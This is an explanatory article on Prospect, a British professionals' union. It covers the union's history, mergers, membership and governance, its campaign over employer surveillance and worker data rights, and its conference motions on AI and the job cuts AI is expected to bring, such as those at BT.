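# Prospect: the union's history, its members and its turn to technology and AI

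## What is Prospect, and whom does it represent?

Prospect is a British trade union for people in professional, technical and specialist jobs. It had about 162,000 members at the end of 2025, including scientists, nuclear engineers, air traffic controllers, museum curators, telecoms managers and software developers. Its Bectu division represents people who make film, television and theatre. Two older unions merged to form Prospect on 1 November 2001, and five smaller unions have since joined it. Prospect belongs to the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most large British unions, and is not affiliated with any political party.

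### How a British union works

People join Prospect as individuals, and the union places them in a branch, which usually covers one employer or, for freelancers, one craft or region. Membership gives them advice, legal help and support in a dispute with a manager, but it does not oblige the employer to discuss pay with the union. The union needs recognition for that, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that the union may bargain for a defined group of staff. Getting recognition can require pressure on the employer. According to Prospect's *Annual Report 2025*, Newcastle International Airport agreed to recognition that year after a strong vote for industrial action.

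Recognition allows collective bargaining, which is negotiation over pay and conditions for the whole group. In 2025 the British Library first offered a 2.4% pay rise. Members rejected two offers before 78% of those voting accepted 3.8%. In the civil service, departments negotiate within a limit that the government publishes each year, which in 2025 was 3.25%, plus 0.5% for particular staffing problems.

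Consultation requires less of an employer, who must seek the views of workers or their union before making a decision but need not agree with them. An employer planning 20 or more redundancies must by law consult the recognised union, and can be ordered to pay the affected workers if it does not. In 2025 a tribunal awarded a group of Prospect members 84 days' pay, out of a maximum of 90, because their employer had not consulted at all. Much of what the union now asks for on AI is consultation in this sense.

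An access agreement lets a union speak to an employer's staff, in person or online, but unlike recognition, it gives the union no right to bargain for them. The Employment Rights Act 2025 strengthened unions' rights to enter workplaces and to seek recognition, and Prospect set up a National Organising Unit that year to use those rights.

### Two founding unions and five mergers

The older of Prospect's two predecessors began as an association that power station engineers founded in 1913. It became the Electrical Power Engineers' Association in 1917 and gained standing in 1918, when the main electricians' union lost the right to negotiate for the industry's managers. The TUC expelled the association in 1972 for registering under the Industrial Relations Act, against TUC policy, and readmitted it a year later. In 1976 it began admitting engineers and managers from other industries, and soon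 afterwards it became the Engineers' and Managers' Association (EMA).

Prospect's other predecessor was the Institution of Professional Civil Servants, which seventeen departmental associations formed in 1919. They wanted seats on the new Whitley Councils, joint committees of government officials and staff representatives, and together they qualified for two. The Institution grew from 1,534 members in its first year to 99,000 by 1980. It joined the TUC in 1976, after many failed attempts to win its members' consent. Privatisation then moved many of its members out of the civil service, and in 1989 the union changed its name to the Institution of Professionals, Managers and Specialists (IPMS).

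By the time IPMS and EMA merged, both had reason to want a partner, as their combined membership had fallen from about 147,000 in 1980 to 104,000. Prospect (2001) announced at its launch that 85% of IPMS voters and 90% of EMA voters had backed the merger in the July 2001 ballots. The two general secretaries, Paul Noon and Tony Cooper, led the new union jointly. Noon's pitch to professionals who might not think of themselves as union people was that "from Madonna to Michael Owen, everyone needs an agent at work."

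Connect joined Prospect on 1 January 2010 with some 20,000 members, mostly managers and professionals in telecoms. It descended from a 1912 society of Post Office engineering inspectors and had its base in BT, the former state telephone company. Aspect, a union of about 4,100 school inspectors and other professionals in children's services, followed in 2012. The next two mergers were with the colliery managers' union BACM-TEAM, on 3 November 2014, and the Association of Principal Fire Officers, on 7 November 2016, according to the Certification Office, the public body that keeps the register of unions.

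The merger that changed Prospect's character most was with Bectu, the broadcasting, film and theatre union, on 1 January 2017. Money was a large part of the reason, as Bectu had a deficit in its staff pension scheme, which its general secretary, Gerry Morrissey, expected to keep holding the union back if it stayed independent. The *Morning Star* journalist Conrad Landin reported in *Bectu members to merge with Prospect union* that 83% of voters supported the merger on a turnout of 18%, so roughly 15% of Bectu's members voted yes. Some members thought Prospect "right wing", and others worried that producers would pay less respect to a general union. Bectu gave up its affiliations to the Labour Party and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. It kept its name and was to be Prospect's largest sector (the union's word for its big industrial divisions).

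### How many members, and where the growth came from

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| November 2001 (launch) | 104,000 |
| End of 2021 | 149,367 |
| End of 2022 | 154,715 |
| End of 2023 | 156,951 |
| End of 2024 | 159,377 |
| End of 2025 | 162,174 |

The 2024 figure comes from Prospect's *Annual Return for a Trade Union*, the form AR21 that unions file with the Certification Office. The union's annual report gives a figure eleven lower. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Prospect's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), and the 2025 figure is the union's own count.

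Mergers account for most of Prospect's growth, probably by a wide margin. Membership rose by about 55,000 between the union's launch and the end of 2024. Connect and Aspect brought in about 24,000 people, equal to 44% of the rise. Bectu, the colliery managers and the fire officers needed to add only about 3,500 more between them to take the share past half, and Bectu alone must have brought in several times that number to be the largest sector. The estimate is rough because some people who arrived through mergers have since retired or left, and new recruits have replaced them.

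In the last few years, by contrast, Prospect has grown by recruiting. It added about 12,800 members between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. Nearly 20,000 people joined in 2025 and about 17,000 left, so the union has to replace more than a tenth of its membership every year to stay the same size.

Prospect's official 2024 return breaks down membership by location, but not by sector, sex or employment status. It lists 151,998 members in Great Britain, 2,342 in Northern Ireland, 28 in the Irish Republic and 5,009 elsewhere, including the Channel Islands. At the end of 2021, about 69% of members were men and 31% were women. Recruitment has been shifting that balance slightly, as women made up 40% of new joiners in 2023.

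### The members and their employers

Prospect says it negotiates with more than 300 employers. It has seven sectors. Public Services, the closest to the old Institution, has members at the Met Office, the National Physical Laboratory (which maintains Britain's measurement standards), the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and many other bodies. Defence covers the Ministry of Defence's civilian staff and workers at contractors such as BAE Systems, Babcock and QinetiQ, at the Devonport and Rosyth dockyards, and at AWE, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads. Energy covers the nuclear sites at Sellafield and Dounreay, EDF Energy, National Grid and most of the companies that run local power networks.

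Aviation became its own sector in 2025. It centres on NATS, the air traffic control company, where controllers and the engineers who maintain their systems have separate branches. Heritage includes the National Trust, the British Library, the British Museum and Tate. Prospect also has branches for archaeologists, prison service staff and Scottish football referees.

Because of this spread, Prospect often represents staff at both a regulator and the organisations it regulates. It has branches at the Office for Nuclear Regulation and at Sellafield, at the Civil Aviation Authority and at NATS, and at the communications regulator Ofcom and at BT. That gives it technical knowledge from both sides when it comments on regulation, though it presumably also has to handle difficult conversations when the two disagree.

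Bectu represents both staff and freelancers. The staff work for the BBC, where the union has more than thirty branches, and for ITV, Channel 4, Sky, the National Theatre, the Royal Ballet and Opera and the West End theatres, among others. Freelance film and television crews belong to branches for their craft: camera, sound, lighting, costume, props, hair and make-up, and newer trades such as intimacy coordination. Freelancers who move from one production to the next have no lasting employer to recognise a union, so Bectu seeks agreements for whole parts of the industry with Pact, the association of independent producers. In 2025 it was proposing two new agreements, one for crews on unscripted programmes and one for freelancers on films with budgets under £30 million.

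Prospect formally set up its Information Technology and Telecommunications sector in 2022. The sector combines the old Connect membership at BT, Openreach, EE and Vodafone with the much newer Tech Workers Branch. The branch was already growing fast in 2023, when the union was representing members through restructuring at Twitter, Spotify and Meta. Prospect's *Tech Workers Survey, Autumn 2025* (2025) puts the branch at 3,000 members, which makes it one of the union's largest but still only about 2% of total membership. About 250 people, most of them Prospect members, answered the survey, and half said they had been asked to opt out of the legal limits on working time. Prospect regards this as very unusual in other industries.

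The branch's membership has not yet led to bargaining rights at the big technology companies. At the end of 2025 Prospect was still preparing its recognition campaigns in the industry, and by late 2026 it had access, but not recognition, at Meta and Google.

### Who runs the union

The National Conference, a meeting of branch delegates held every two years, most recently in June 2026, sets the union's policy. Its decisions bind the leadership on practical matters. For example, a 2014 motion requires the union to publish how many of its employees fall in each salary band, and the 2022 conference tied most subscription rates to inflation, with a minimum annual rise of 1% and a maximum of 3%. Sectors hold their own conferences in the years between.

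A National Executive Committee of elected members governs the union between National Conferences. Its 28 current members began two-year terms on 9 June 2026. Ele Wade won re-election as President unopposed, according to Bectu's *National Executive Committee election results 2026-2028* (2026). Wade is a senior patent examiner at the Intellectual Property Office and has sat on the committee since 2014. The Vice President, Alice Black, is a freelancer in live events in Scotland, and the Deputy Vice President, Eamonn Guilfoyle, works for the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The union relies on more than 6,000 volunteer representatives in workplaces, supported by about 250 paid staff.

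The general secretary, Mike Clancy, leads that staff and is the union's public voice. Clancy grew up in Liverpool, studied law and then industrial relations, and began his career as a researcher, and later a negotiator, at the Clearing Bank Union, which represented bank staff. He moved to the EMA in 1989 as an area secretary, was a national officer at the time of the 2001 merger, and became Prospect's deputy general secretary in 2004. Members elected him general secretary in 2012 and most recently re-elected him in March 2022. He also sits on the TUC's General Council and, since 2025, on the Defence Industrial Joint Council, which brings together the Ministry of Defence and industry. In the union's report for 2025, Clancy apologised to members for a cyber breach of its systems. After the breach, 112 people asked to see the data Prospect held on them and 102 asked for it to be deleted.

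When Prospect published that report in May 2026, Clancy had four deputies: Sue Ferns, the senior deputy general secretary, Philippa Childs, Steve Thomas and Rachel Curley. Ferns also sits on the board of the energy department, while Childs heads Bectu and sits on the Creative Industries Taskforce. Kieren Walters was director of communications and research. Andrew Pakes, a leading figure in the union's work on worker data, held that post in 2023.

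Clancy likes to speak of a "professional style of trade unionism", and Prospect generally prefers negotiating to striking, but it does strike. In February 2023 it balloted civil servants and other public sector staff in more than 40 areas over pay and job cuts. Turnout averaged 72%, and 80% of voters chose to strike. After walkouts in March and May, the government agreed to pay a lump sum of £1,500 to each full-time worker covered by its pay guidance.

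Prospect is independent of political parties but takes part in politics. British unions must pay for political activity from a separate fund, and 60,313 Prospect members were contributing to the union's fund at the end of 2024. Prospect spent £64,000 from it that year, according to its return. The largest sums went to Incomes Data Research and the research group More in Common. The Socialist Environment and Resources Association received £8,000, and no party received anything.

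## How did worker data become a priority for the union?

Worker data is the information an employer collects about its staff, such as where they are, what they do on a computer, how much they produce and how managers or customers rate them. Prospect seems to have first raised the subject in public in 2019, as part of a wider argument about automation, and launched a separate campaign on it in February 2020. The pandemic began weeks later, and many members started working from home on their employers' laptops and phones. By early 2022 the union had guides for its representatives on how to question monitoring software and bargain over it.

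Andrew Pakes, a former president of the National Union of Students, led this work. He was Prospect's director of communications and research by July 2019 and also a deputy general secretary by April 2021. HR Magazine ranked him 15th on its 2021 list of influential thinkers on human resources (*Andrew Pakes, director of communications and research, Prospect*). In July 2024 he became the Labour and Co-operative MP for Peterborough, with a majority of 118 votes.

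### From automation to data

Around the end of 2017, Prospect discussed digital technology at length in an article for the TUC. The article covered research spending, productivity, the shortage of women in technology jobs and how rarely employers asked workers about new equipment, but it did not mention the data that employers gather on their staff.

The union tended to favour automation. In Prospect's *British workers shouldn’t be worried that the robots are coming*, from late 2019, Pakes agreed with a committee of MPs that Britain had too few robots. In a 2018 survey, 54% of young Prospect members were optimistic about technology's effect on their work, and 5% were pessimistic. But the union complained that workers had no say. In a May 2019 YouGov poll for Prospect, 58% of people were not confident their employer would consult or involve them in decisions about new technology. Clancy overstated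 this as "nearly two thirds" in Prospect's *UK risks losing out on robots and automation*.

Worker data became part of the argument that summer, when Pakes (2019) published *New technology can bring huge benefits*. He urged business and government to recognise concerns about who owns data and how employers use it to monitor people, for example by timing their toilet breaks. He also complained that neither the government's AI Council nor its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had a worker representative in its governance. Data took up only a few lines of the article, which was mostly about consultation and productivity.

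In September 2019 Prospect took a motion on AI and new technology to the TUC's annual Congress in Brighton. Ele Wade, then the union's vice president, spoke for it, and delegates passed it, according to Prospect's *Tech workers need a collective voice*. In its original text, Prospect asked the TUC to campaign for workers' voice in new technology, including through technology agreements with employers. An amendment from another union, Community, added the clause on workers' ownership of their data and the call for a law on the fair use of algorithms in workplace decisions. The two versions are in the TUC's *Motion 20 Collective voice in artificial intelligence and new technology* (2019) and the final TUC text.

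The subject came up later at Prospect's own conferences. The union cancelled its 2020 National Conference, and the contents page of its *National Conference agenda 2022* (2022) lists twelve sections of motions, none on technology, although Clancy promised delegates a major debate on the future of work. The earliest traceable conference motion on workplace surveillance dates from May 2023, when the Forestry Scotland branch proposed one to the Public Services Sector. Branches may have raised the issue earlier under other headings. Still, the order of events suggests that Pakes and his colleagues at head office identified the issue and brought it to the members.

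### The February 2020 survey

Prospect launched its campaign on 12 February 2020 with the results of a survey of more than 7,500 people. The respondents were Prospect's own members, according to Pakes's *Why Big Data is becoming the front line in the battle*. Prospect's *Union reveals that half of workers don’t know what data their boss* (2020) reports that 48% were not confident that they knew what data their employer collected about them, and 34% were not confident that the employer would use it appropriately. Each figure combines the answers "not confident" and "not confident at all".

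The survey is decent evidence that Prospect's members were uneasy, but it does not support the headline that half of workers "don't know" what their boss collects. It measured how confident members felt, and nobody compared their answers with the data employers held. Prospect's members also differ from the workforce as a whole. Many work in IT, telecoms and research, so they may well know more about data collection than most people, and if so, a general sample would have been even less confident. But members who already worried about monitoring were probably more likely to reply. Prospect also had an interest in a striking result, since it published a list of demands with the survey.

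The union wanted employers to write commitments on data into contracts and collective agreements. It wanted staff to be able to check and challenge how managers used data in decisions about them, and to help oversee that use. It also asked for a legal duty on employers to consult before changing how they used data, a right to disconnect, and union seats on the public bodies that write guidance on AI.

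Prospect had outside help with this work. It belongs to UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, where Christina Colclough worked on digital technology. She helped develop WeClock, an app that lets workers record their working day and share the results with their union. Pakes had described a similar UNI project, Spotlight, as a Fitbit for workers, who would own the data and could use it as evidence against an employer's account. In *Collective voices on data*, Pakes (2020) also announced a pilot with the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation, to bring data into collective bargaining and train representatives to negotiate over it.

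### Monitoring at home and the right to disconnect

When offices closed in March 2020, many employers bought software to monitor staff working remotely. Computer Weekly's *Employees overwhelmingly hostile to workplace monitoring tech* reported that global demand for it was up 87% that April. Members brought Prospect more cases about technology during the pandemic, although the union did not publish a count. Some employers had put GPS tracking on work phones without consulting anyone. One had introduced software that set average times for tasks and recorded how long people spent on each job. In other cases, managers used figures from productivity software in performance reviews.

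Opinium's polls for Prospect give a better idea of the scale of monitoring than the 2020 survey because they covered British workers in general. The share of workers who reported that their employer monitored them rose from 24% in April 2021 to 32% that November. Among people working at home, monitoring by camera rose from 5% to 13% over roughly the same period. The polls cover only monitoring that workers knew about, so some of the increase could come from greater awareness. Prospect also reported that 52% wanted to ban the use of webcams to monitor remote workers and another 28% wanted heavy regulation. LabourList's *Surveillance isn’t new*, an article about the union's campaign, misreported this as 80% in favour of a ban.

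Prospect wanted collective rights over data as well as individual ones, and it used the A-level results of August 2020 as an example. The government had cancelled exams and used an algorithm to help set grades, then abandoned the results after students protested. In a LabourList article that month, Prospect pointed out that the algorithm had penalised students in larger classes, and therefore state schools. The union argued that data protection law focuses on individual privacy and deals poorly with unfairness to a whole group. A student could have obtained all the data held on them without discovering that pattern, and a worker rejected by recruitment software is in the same position.

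Prospect asked nearly 70 representatives and activists what it should do next before an online event called "Taming the Algorithm", held around the TUC Congress that September. They asked for training, support in negotiations and firmer boundaries between work and home. Some also warned the union not to waste effort bargaining for rights that workers already had by law, such as access to their own data.

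The right to disconnect became the most visible part of the campaign. The proposed right would protect workers from being contacted about work outside working hours and from being expected to reply. Prospect had asked for it before the pandemic, in the February 2020 list. That version also covered vehicle trackers and wearable devices that keep recording in a worker's own time. Home working made the case much easier to make to the public. In November 2020 the union published a guide to negotiating such a right with employers. LabourList's *We must fight to ensure every worker has the right to disconnect* (2020) gave options ranging from strict rules on when managers may contact staff to regular calendar reminders about reasonable hours.

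Prospect borrowed the idea of a right to disconnect from abroad. As Pakes (2021) explained in *The right to disconnect*, French law has since 2017 required companies with more than 50 employees to negotiate policies on switching off. Telefónica signed a Europe-wide agreement with unions in 2018. In spring 2021 Prospect asked the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, to consult on a British version. In its polling, two-thirds of remote workers supported the idea, about a third found it hard to switch off, and nearly one in five reported working at least four extra unpaid hours a week. According to *What do data rights do for workers?*, a study of British unions by Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024), Prospect also opened talks with Vodafone about negotiating annually when staff could stop using their devices.

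In *Proposed right to disconnect lacks joined up thinking*, the law blog Employment Law Worldview accepted that home working blurs the line between work and rest, but was less convinced that surveillance belonged among the risks the campaign cited. The objection has some force, since an employer can monitor people closely from nine to five and never email them at night. The campaign did not change the law. The government never brought forward the Employment Bill that Prospect hoped to amend, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 contains no right to disconnect.

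### The guides of 2020 and 2021

Prospect did more lasting work on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). A DPIA is a written risk assessment that an organisation must complete before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. It should describe the planned use and its purpose, consider whether the organisation needs the data at all, and set out how it will reduce any harm. Prospect saw that a DPIA, which most organisations treat as a task for lawyers and IT staff, could also give a union a reason to ask questions before a system was running.

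The union published guidance for representatives on DPIAs in December 2020. IFOW, Colclough, the academic Phoebe Moore and the data consultancy AWO helped to write it (IFOW, 2020). In January 2021 Prospect was pressing the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to update its code for employers. The ICO consulted on this between August and October 2021 and published new guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023.

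Prospect followed this with a broader guide, *Digital technology* (2021), dated December and launched on 15 February 2022. It covers algorithmic management, which means using software to allocate, monitor or assess work, or to help decide on hiring, promotion and discipline. It gives examples from members' employers. The Ministry of Defence, for instance, had installed an attendance system whose supplier advertised that it could automatically open disciplinary procedures when it detected certain patterns of absence.

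Prospect names four pillars of workers' voice over technology in the guide:

- transparency: workers know what data the employer collects and why
- involvement: they take part in impact assessments and reviews
- collective bargaining: the union negotiates over data as it does over pay
- redress: people can challenge harmful or discriminatory decisions

Separately, it sets out four things representatives should do: consult with the employer, negotiate an agreement, challenge the employer publicly if necessary, and organise members throughout so that the union has some leverage. Confusingly, Prospect calls these activities "pillars" too.

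In March 2022 the union was looking for members to serve as data representatives, alongside its existing health and safety representatives. By April 2023 it was training representatives in digital rights, as Prospect's *A union voice in AI at work* reported.

### How a representative might use a DPIA

Suppose an employer puts GPS tracking on field engineers' work phones and says it is for their safety. Under Prospect's approach, the representative first asks for the DPIA. If there isn't one, or if the employer did not consult the union on it, the representative asks why.

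The representative then compares the stated purpose with the data. Safety is a good reason to be able to find a lone engineer in an emergency, but a much weaker one for keeping a permanent record of everyone's movements, letting line managers browse it, or tracking people after their shift ends. The representative also asks who else handles the data, whether it leaves the country, what risks the employer has identified and when it will review the system. Members can explain how the tracking works in practice, which the people who wrote the DPIA may not know.

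A union representative can accept a tracker and negotiate limits on its use. Prospect reports that a tracking system at Natural Resources Wales was a welcome protection for staff in hazardous jobs, such as patrolling for illegal fishing, because it could locate them in an emergency. The union usually wants a written agreement that limits the data to its original purpose, keeps it out of disciplinary cases and commits the employer to regular reviews. Representatives can cite precedents for specific terms. According to Pakes, unions at the Environment Agency negotiated a "privacy switch" for vehicle trackers so that staff could turn tracking off when they were not on business. Northumbrian Water gave drivers an app that showed them all their own data.

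Task-allocation software is harder to deal with because it can change the pace of work. The representative would want to know how the employer calculated its average times, whether they allow for difficult jobs or disabled staff, and whether missing them could count against someone in an appraisal. An agreement could rule out using missed times in appraisals, or require a manager to hear the worker's explanation first.

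If the employer refuses to discuss any of this, the union can campaign publicly. Prospect also believes it can complain to the ICO on members' behalf.

### What the law requires

The UK GDPR, the British version of the European Union's data protection regulation, requires employers to have a lawful basis for collecting data about staff. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because people who depend on an employer for their living cannot freely refuse. Employers must tell workers what they collect, why, and how long they will keep it. They must also carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing and give workers copies of their own data on request.

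The duty to consult is weaker than Prospect's guide suggests. Prospect told representatives that the law obliges employers to consult workers and unions about surveillance technology, but the UK GDPR requires an employer preparing a DPIA to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, only "where appropriate", and the employer initially decides when that is. Dencik and colleagues cite the legal scholar Abraha's warning that consultation will therefore depend on the employer's willingness. Data protection law also does not require an employer to give the union the finished DPIA, accept the union's objections or sign an agreement.

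Representatives can sometimes achieve more with older laws. An employer that recognises a union must disclose information the union needs for collective bargaining, and the union can take a refusal to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that rules on such disputes. Employers must also consult safety representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology. A representative who objects to task-allocation software may therefore have more success arguing that it makes people rush dangerous work than arguing about data.

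The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the duty to carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) and added no duty to consult unions. Its most important change for workers concerns significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, such as rejecting a job applicant. Previously an employer could make such decisions only if a contract required them, another law authorised them or the person explicitly consented. The Act allows such decisions much more widely, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must still tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human review. The Act also confirms that an employer answering a request for personal data need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. On balance, the law gives union representatives slightly less support than it did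 in 2021.

### Are data rights a distraction?

Dencik and colleagues question whether unions should put so much effort into data rights. They interviewed senior officials at 15 British unions, including Prospect, in 2021 and read six union documents, one of which was Prospect's 2020 report on worker data. Many of the officials found data rights useful for raising problems with employers. But these rights mostly belong to individuals, while a monitoring system changes conditions for everyone in a workplace. Campaigning for data rights can also mean accepting that the technology is coming, and even helping to make it respectable. One official worried that by taking part in its governance "you are sort of sanctioning its use". The researchers would rather see unions build their general power at work. They point to Germany, where works councils, which staff elect to represent them, can veto some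 uses of technology.

They make a strong case that data law is a poor substitute for bargaining power, but their evidence that it distracts unions from gaining that power is weaker. The interviews record what officials thought when most unions had only just taken up the subject, and cannot show that any union organised less because it worked on data.

Prospect already agreed with much of the diagnosis. It had argued since 2020 that individual privacy was not enough, and its interviewee told the researchers that the ICO did not deal with the data of groups. The union planned to use individual rights to find out what an employer was doing, then use collective bargaining to change it, negotiating over data as it did over pay. But collective agreements are not legally binding, as an official of the Communication Workers Union pointed out, so an employer can abandon one. Many private employers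 do not bargain with a union at all. Prospect's interviewee wanted the union to be realistic about those workplaces, where individual data rights may be the only ones that staff can use. That seems the best argument for continuing to work on those rights.

Prospect's own examples partly support the critics. Its members at BT set up a Data Rights sub-committee and won assurances about monitoring data, though important issues remained unresolved at the end of 2021. At the Animal and Plant Health Agency, the branch objected to software that told field staff which farms to visit and in what order, fearing that managers would use it to judge performance. The agency dropped the software, but its reason was that staff planned their visits more efficiently without it. Most of the agreements in the guide came from employers that already negotiated with unions. A DPIA helped representatives there ask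 better questions, but they could expect answers largely because of that existing relationship.

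## Why did Prospect's members make AI a central concern?

Many Prospect members expected to lose work to AI. Members also build AI, use it in skilled jobs and apply for posts through software that sifts candidates, and they were doing all of this by 2021. But AI did not get its own section on the National Conference agenda until 2024, a year after BT said it expected AI to replace about 10,000 jobs. Delegates have since passed nine motions on AI and related technology, six of them from branches in telecoms or in film and television.

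### Members who build AI and members who use it

Prospect's 2021 guide for representatives describes members working at the forefront of AI research. Alan Turing did some of the earliest work in the field at the National Physical Laboratory, where specialists now apply AI to biotechnology and drug-resistant infections. At Adastral Park, BT's research centre in Suffolk, researchers develop AI for cyber security and customer service. The Tech Workers Branch includes software engineers and data analysts at many companies.

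Other members use AI in jobs that depend on their expertise. Met Office staff in Exeter run models that help turn about half a million observations a day into weather forecasts. Staff at NATS, the air traffic control company, use machine learning to predict possible safety incidents and reduce delays in bad weather. National Grid engineers use it to find faults in pylons from drone images. In each case, AI helped experts whom the employer still needed. But these examples come from the union's own short descriptions, written before the release of ChatGPT, and don't show how the staff felt about the technology.

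In a survey of 3,000 Prospect members in the civil service in summer 2025, 47% agreed that new technologies such as AI could help them work more effectively or efficiently, PoliticsHome reported. But only 24% were confident that they would get the training to take advantage of these technologies, while 49% were not. In the government's own staff survey that autumn, a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*.

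### Members whom software selects

The civil service also uses software to choose its staff. By 2021 more than fifty departments had adopted an online testing system for recruitment and promotion, which had reportedly saved £3.5 million on reading applications. Its supplier, PSI, promoted AI as a way to remove bias from hiring. It is unclear how much of the sifting relied on AI rather than ordinary computer-marked tests, and a rejected candidate would find it hard to tell.

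One person can be in several of these positions. A government data scientist might build models, use a chatbot to summarise reports, and have an application for promotion rejected by an automated system before any manager reads it. Members who are enthusiastic about AI as a tool may still object to how an employer uses it on them.

### Job cuts at BT

BT announced in May 2023 that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by 2030. About 15,000 would go as it finished building its fibre network, according to ITPro's *BT to slash 55k jobs by 2030 in “brutal” cost-saving plan*. The BT Business branch later quoted the company's outgoing chief executive as expecting AI to replace 10,000 jobs. Total Telecom's *BT cuts 5000 jobs as Openreach bleeds customers* reported that the plan would leave BT with 75,000 to 90,000 people.

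Allison Kirkby, who became BT's chief executive in February 2024, told the Financial Times in June 2025 that the planned job cuts "did not reflect the full potential of AI" and that BT might be even smaller by the end of the decade. RTÉ reported her remarks in *BT boss Kirkby expects AI to deepen job cuts, FT reports*. In May 2026 BT set a target of 75,000 to 80,000 workers by March 2030, at the low end of the 2023 range, and said that AI and automation would help it reach that target.

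BT's workforce had already fallen from 120,000 to 108,000 in two years. The number of subcontractors rose by 3,000 while the number of direct employees fell by 15,000, from 92,000 to 77,000, according to TelecomTV's *BT plans further cuts as sales growth proves elusive*. BT's own employees, the people Prospect can most easily represent, therefore accounted for all of the net fall. The cuts then sped up. At the end of September 2026 BT had 90,000 people outside its international business, 7,731 fewer than in March and 11% fewer than a year before, according to EconoTimes' *BT’s Half-Year Pretax Profit Climbs 12% to £1.1 Billion* (2026). It would need to lose at least 10,000 more to reach its target.

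These totals don't show how many jobs were lost to AI, because BT was also selling overseas businesses, retiring old equipment and cutting costs generally. The figure of 10,000 was only a forecast, but it gave Prospect's branches a number and a date from their own employer.

### Bectu: replacement, copying and consent

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, threatens Bectu's members in two ways. It competes with them for work, and it may have been trained on things they made.

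Bectu surveyed 5,597 people in the creative industries in February and March 2025. Only 10% expected AI to have a positive effect on their industry over the next five years, and 59% expected a negative one. Most (62%) had not used AI in their work and did not plan to. Of this group, 70% expected a negative effect, compared with 46% of people who had used AI to make or edit video and 40% of those who had used it for text or images. People who dislike AI are less likely to try it, so these figures don't show that using it makes people less worried.

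The respondents also had other reasons to be pessimistic. Of the 3,453 from film and television, 43% had no work at the time, after a slump that Bectu blames on rising costs, pauses in commissioning and the after-effects of the pandemic. People who are already out of work have more to fear from cheap new competition, so the survey probably measures general insecurity as well as views on AI.

The risks vary by craft. Queen Mary University of London's *BECTU map* lists uses of AI and concerns about it for different Bectu occupations. For writers and producers, the uses include brainstorming, research and structuring episodes. For hair and make-up, costume, props and concept art, the concerns include fewer professionals on set, job losses across design departments and no royalties when software reproduces someone's work. Suppose a make-up artist designs a character's scars, and the production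 then adds them digitally in every later scene. The artist would lose the remaining work and get nothing for the reuse.

Debates about consent in film usually concern actors' faces and voices. Bectu's members do not perform, so their interest in likeness is less direct, although the Queen Mary map raises privacy concerns about datasets of faces. Bectu has also joined the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which wants the government to protect existing copyright law. That helps people who own rights in their work, but an employer normally owns what its staff create, and freelancers often sign their rights away. These workers need their contracts to provide for consent and payment. When Bectu endorsed a report on generative AI in June 2025, its head, Philippa Childs, called for openness about where companies use AI, consultation, particularly with freelancers, and proper pay for human creatives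 (Bectu, 2025).

### From surveillance in 2023 to an AI charter in 2024

In May 2023, Public Services Sector delegates passed a motion on surveillance from Forestry Scotland, which the Department for Transport branch supported. They were worried about cameras on workers' bodies and in vehicles, and about using smartphones to open locks, which could give employers a record of where people had been. The motion asked the union to "collate the concerns of members" and help branches raise them with employers, according to Prospect's *Public service members highlight concerns over digital surveillance at Conference* (2023). It did not mention AI, and it belongs with the union's earlier campaign on worker data. BT announced its job cuts the day after Prospect published that report.

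Prospect's *National Conference agenda 2024* (2024) lists four motions on AI for the June conference in Birmingham. The BT Networks & Digital branch wanted a charter that companies using AI would sign. BT Business wanted a campaign to protect jobs, and safeguards against bias when employers use AI to select staff. The National Executive Committee (NEC) proposed lobbying for a "just digital transition", meaning retraining, job security and a say for workers as jobs change. The Tech Workers Branch wanted workers to have a "right of review" over new technology, including information about the data used to train it. The branch also wanted an independent regulator, arguing that big technology companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

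Delegates passed the two BT motions on 9 June. Bectu's *Prospect National Conference 2024* (2024) describes a lively debate, in which Kris Hampel of BT Business complained that AI, algorithms and automation are "all black boxes that people use". Delegates ran out of time for the other two motions, but Prospect later listed both as resolutions, so they presumably passed at a later session.

The next day Prospect (2024) announced a "groundbreaking charter" that it would push employers to sign. Conference had suggested seven headings:

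- job security
- ethical practices
- training and upskilling
- implementation
- responsible transition
- data privacy
- accountability

These were only headings, and what an employer would promise under each was still undecided. "Job security" could mean no compulsory redundancies because of AI, or only a promise to consult before making them. Clancy said the charter would let good employers set a benchmark for others.

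Prospect does not appear to have published it, and there is no sign that any employer has signed one. *Action taken* (2026), the NEC's account of its work on the 2024 motions, reports that in February 2026, twenty months after the pledge, the union's researchers were still reviewing existing material, with the aim of producing guidance, toolkits or "model charters" for branches. A model charter would differ from what BT Networks & Digital had asked for, because each branch would have to take it to its own employer. BT's branches had been discussing a charter with the company since before the 2024 conference, but the NEC reported no result from those talks either.

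Prospect has a charter with a similar name, the *Tech Workers' Charter* (2023), which came out of a network of technology workers in Scotland. Many of them worked at start-ups too small for union recognition. The charter sets out nine rights that would make technology jobs fairer. Prospect launched it more than a year before the AI pledge.

### The motions of June 2026

Delegates in Brighton passed four more motions on AI, two on 7 June and two on 8 June, as well as an emergency motion on digital sovereignty.

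| Motion | Proposer | What it tells the NEC to do |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Writers, Producers and Directors | Carry out or commission research, and lobby the government to consider a basic income for workers in industries where AI cuts jobs |
| 22 | Education and Children's Services Group | Work with education unions and others for a school curriculum that helps pupils and teachers master digital systems |
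| 23 | Telecoms | Show representatives and members, regularly, what progress the union is making on its AI policies |
| 24 | Channel Four | Press for a law that gives people in creative and technical jobs a right to opt out of generative AI |
| Emergency motion 1 | BT Business | Write a policy on digital sovereignty within 12 months |

A basic income is a regular state payment that people receive whether or not they work. Bectu's *Prospect National Conference 2026* (2026) shows that the motion calls on the government only to consider the benefits of a basic income and doesn't endorse one. Even so, the motion assumes that some jobs will be lost, whereas the BT motions of 2024 were mostly about saving jobs.

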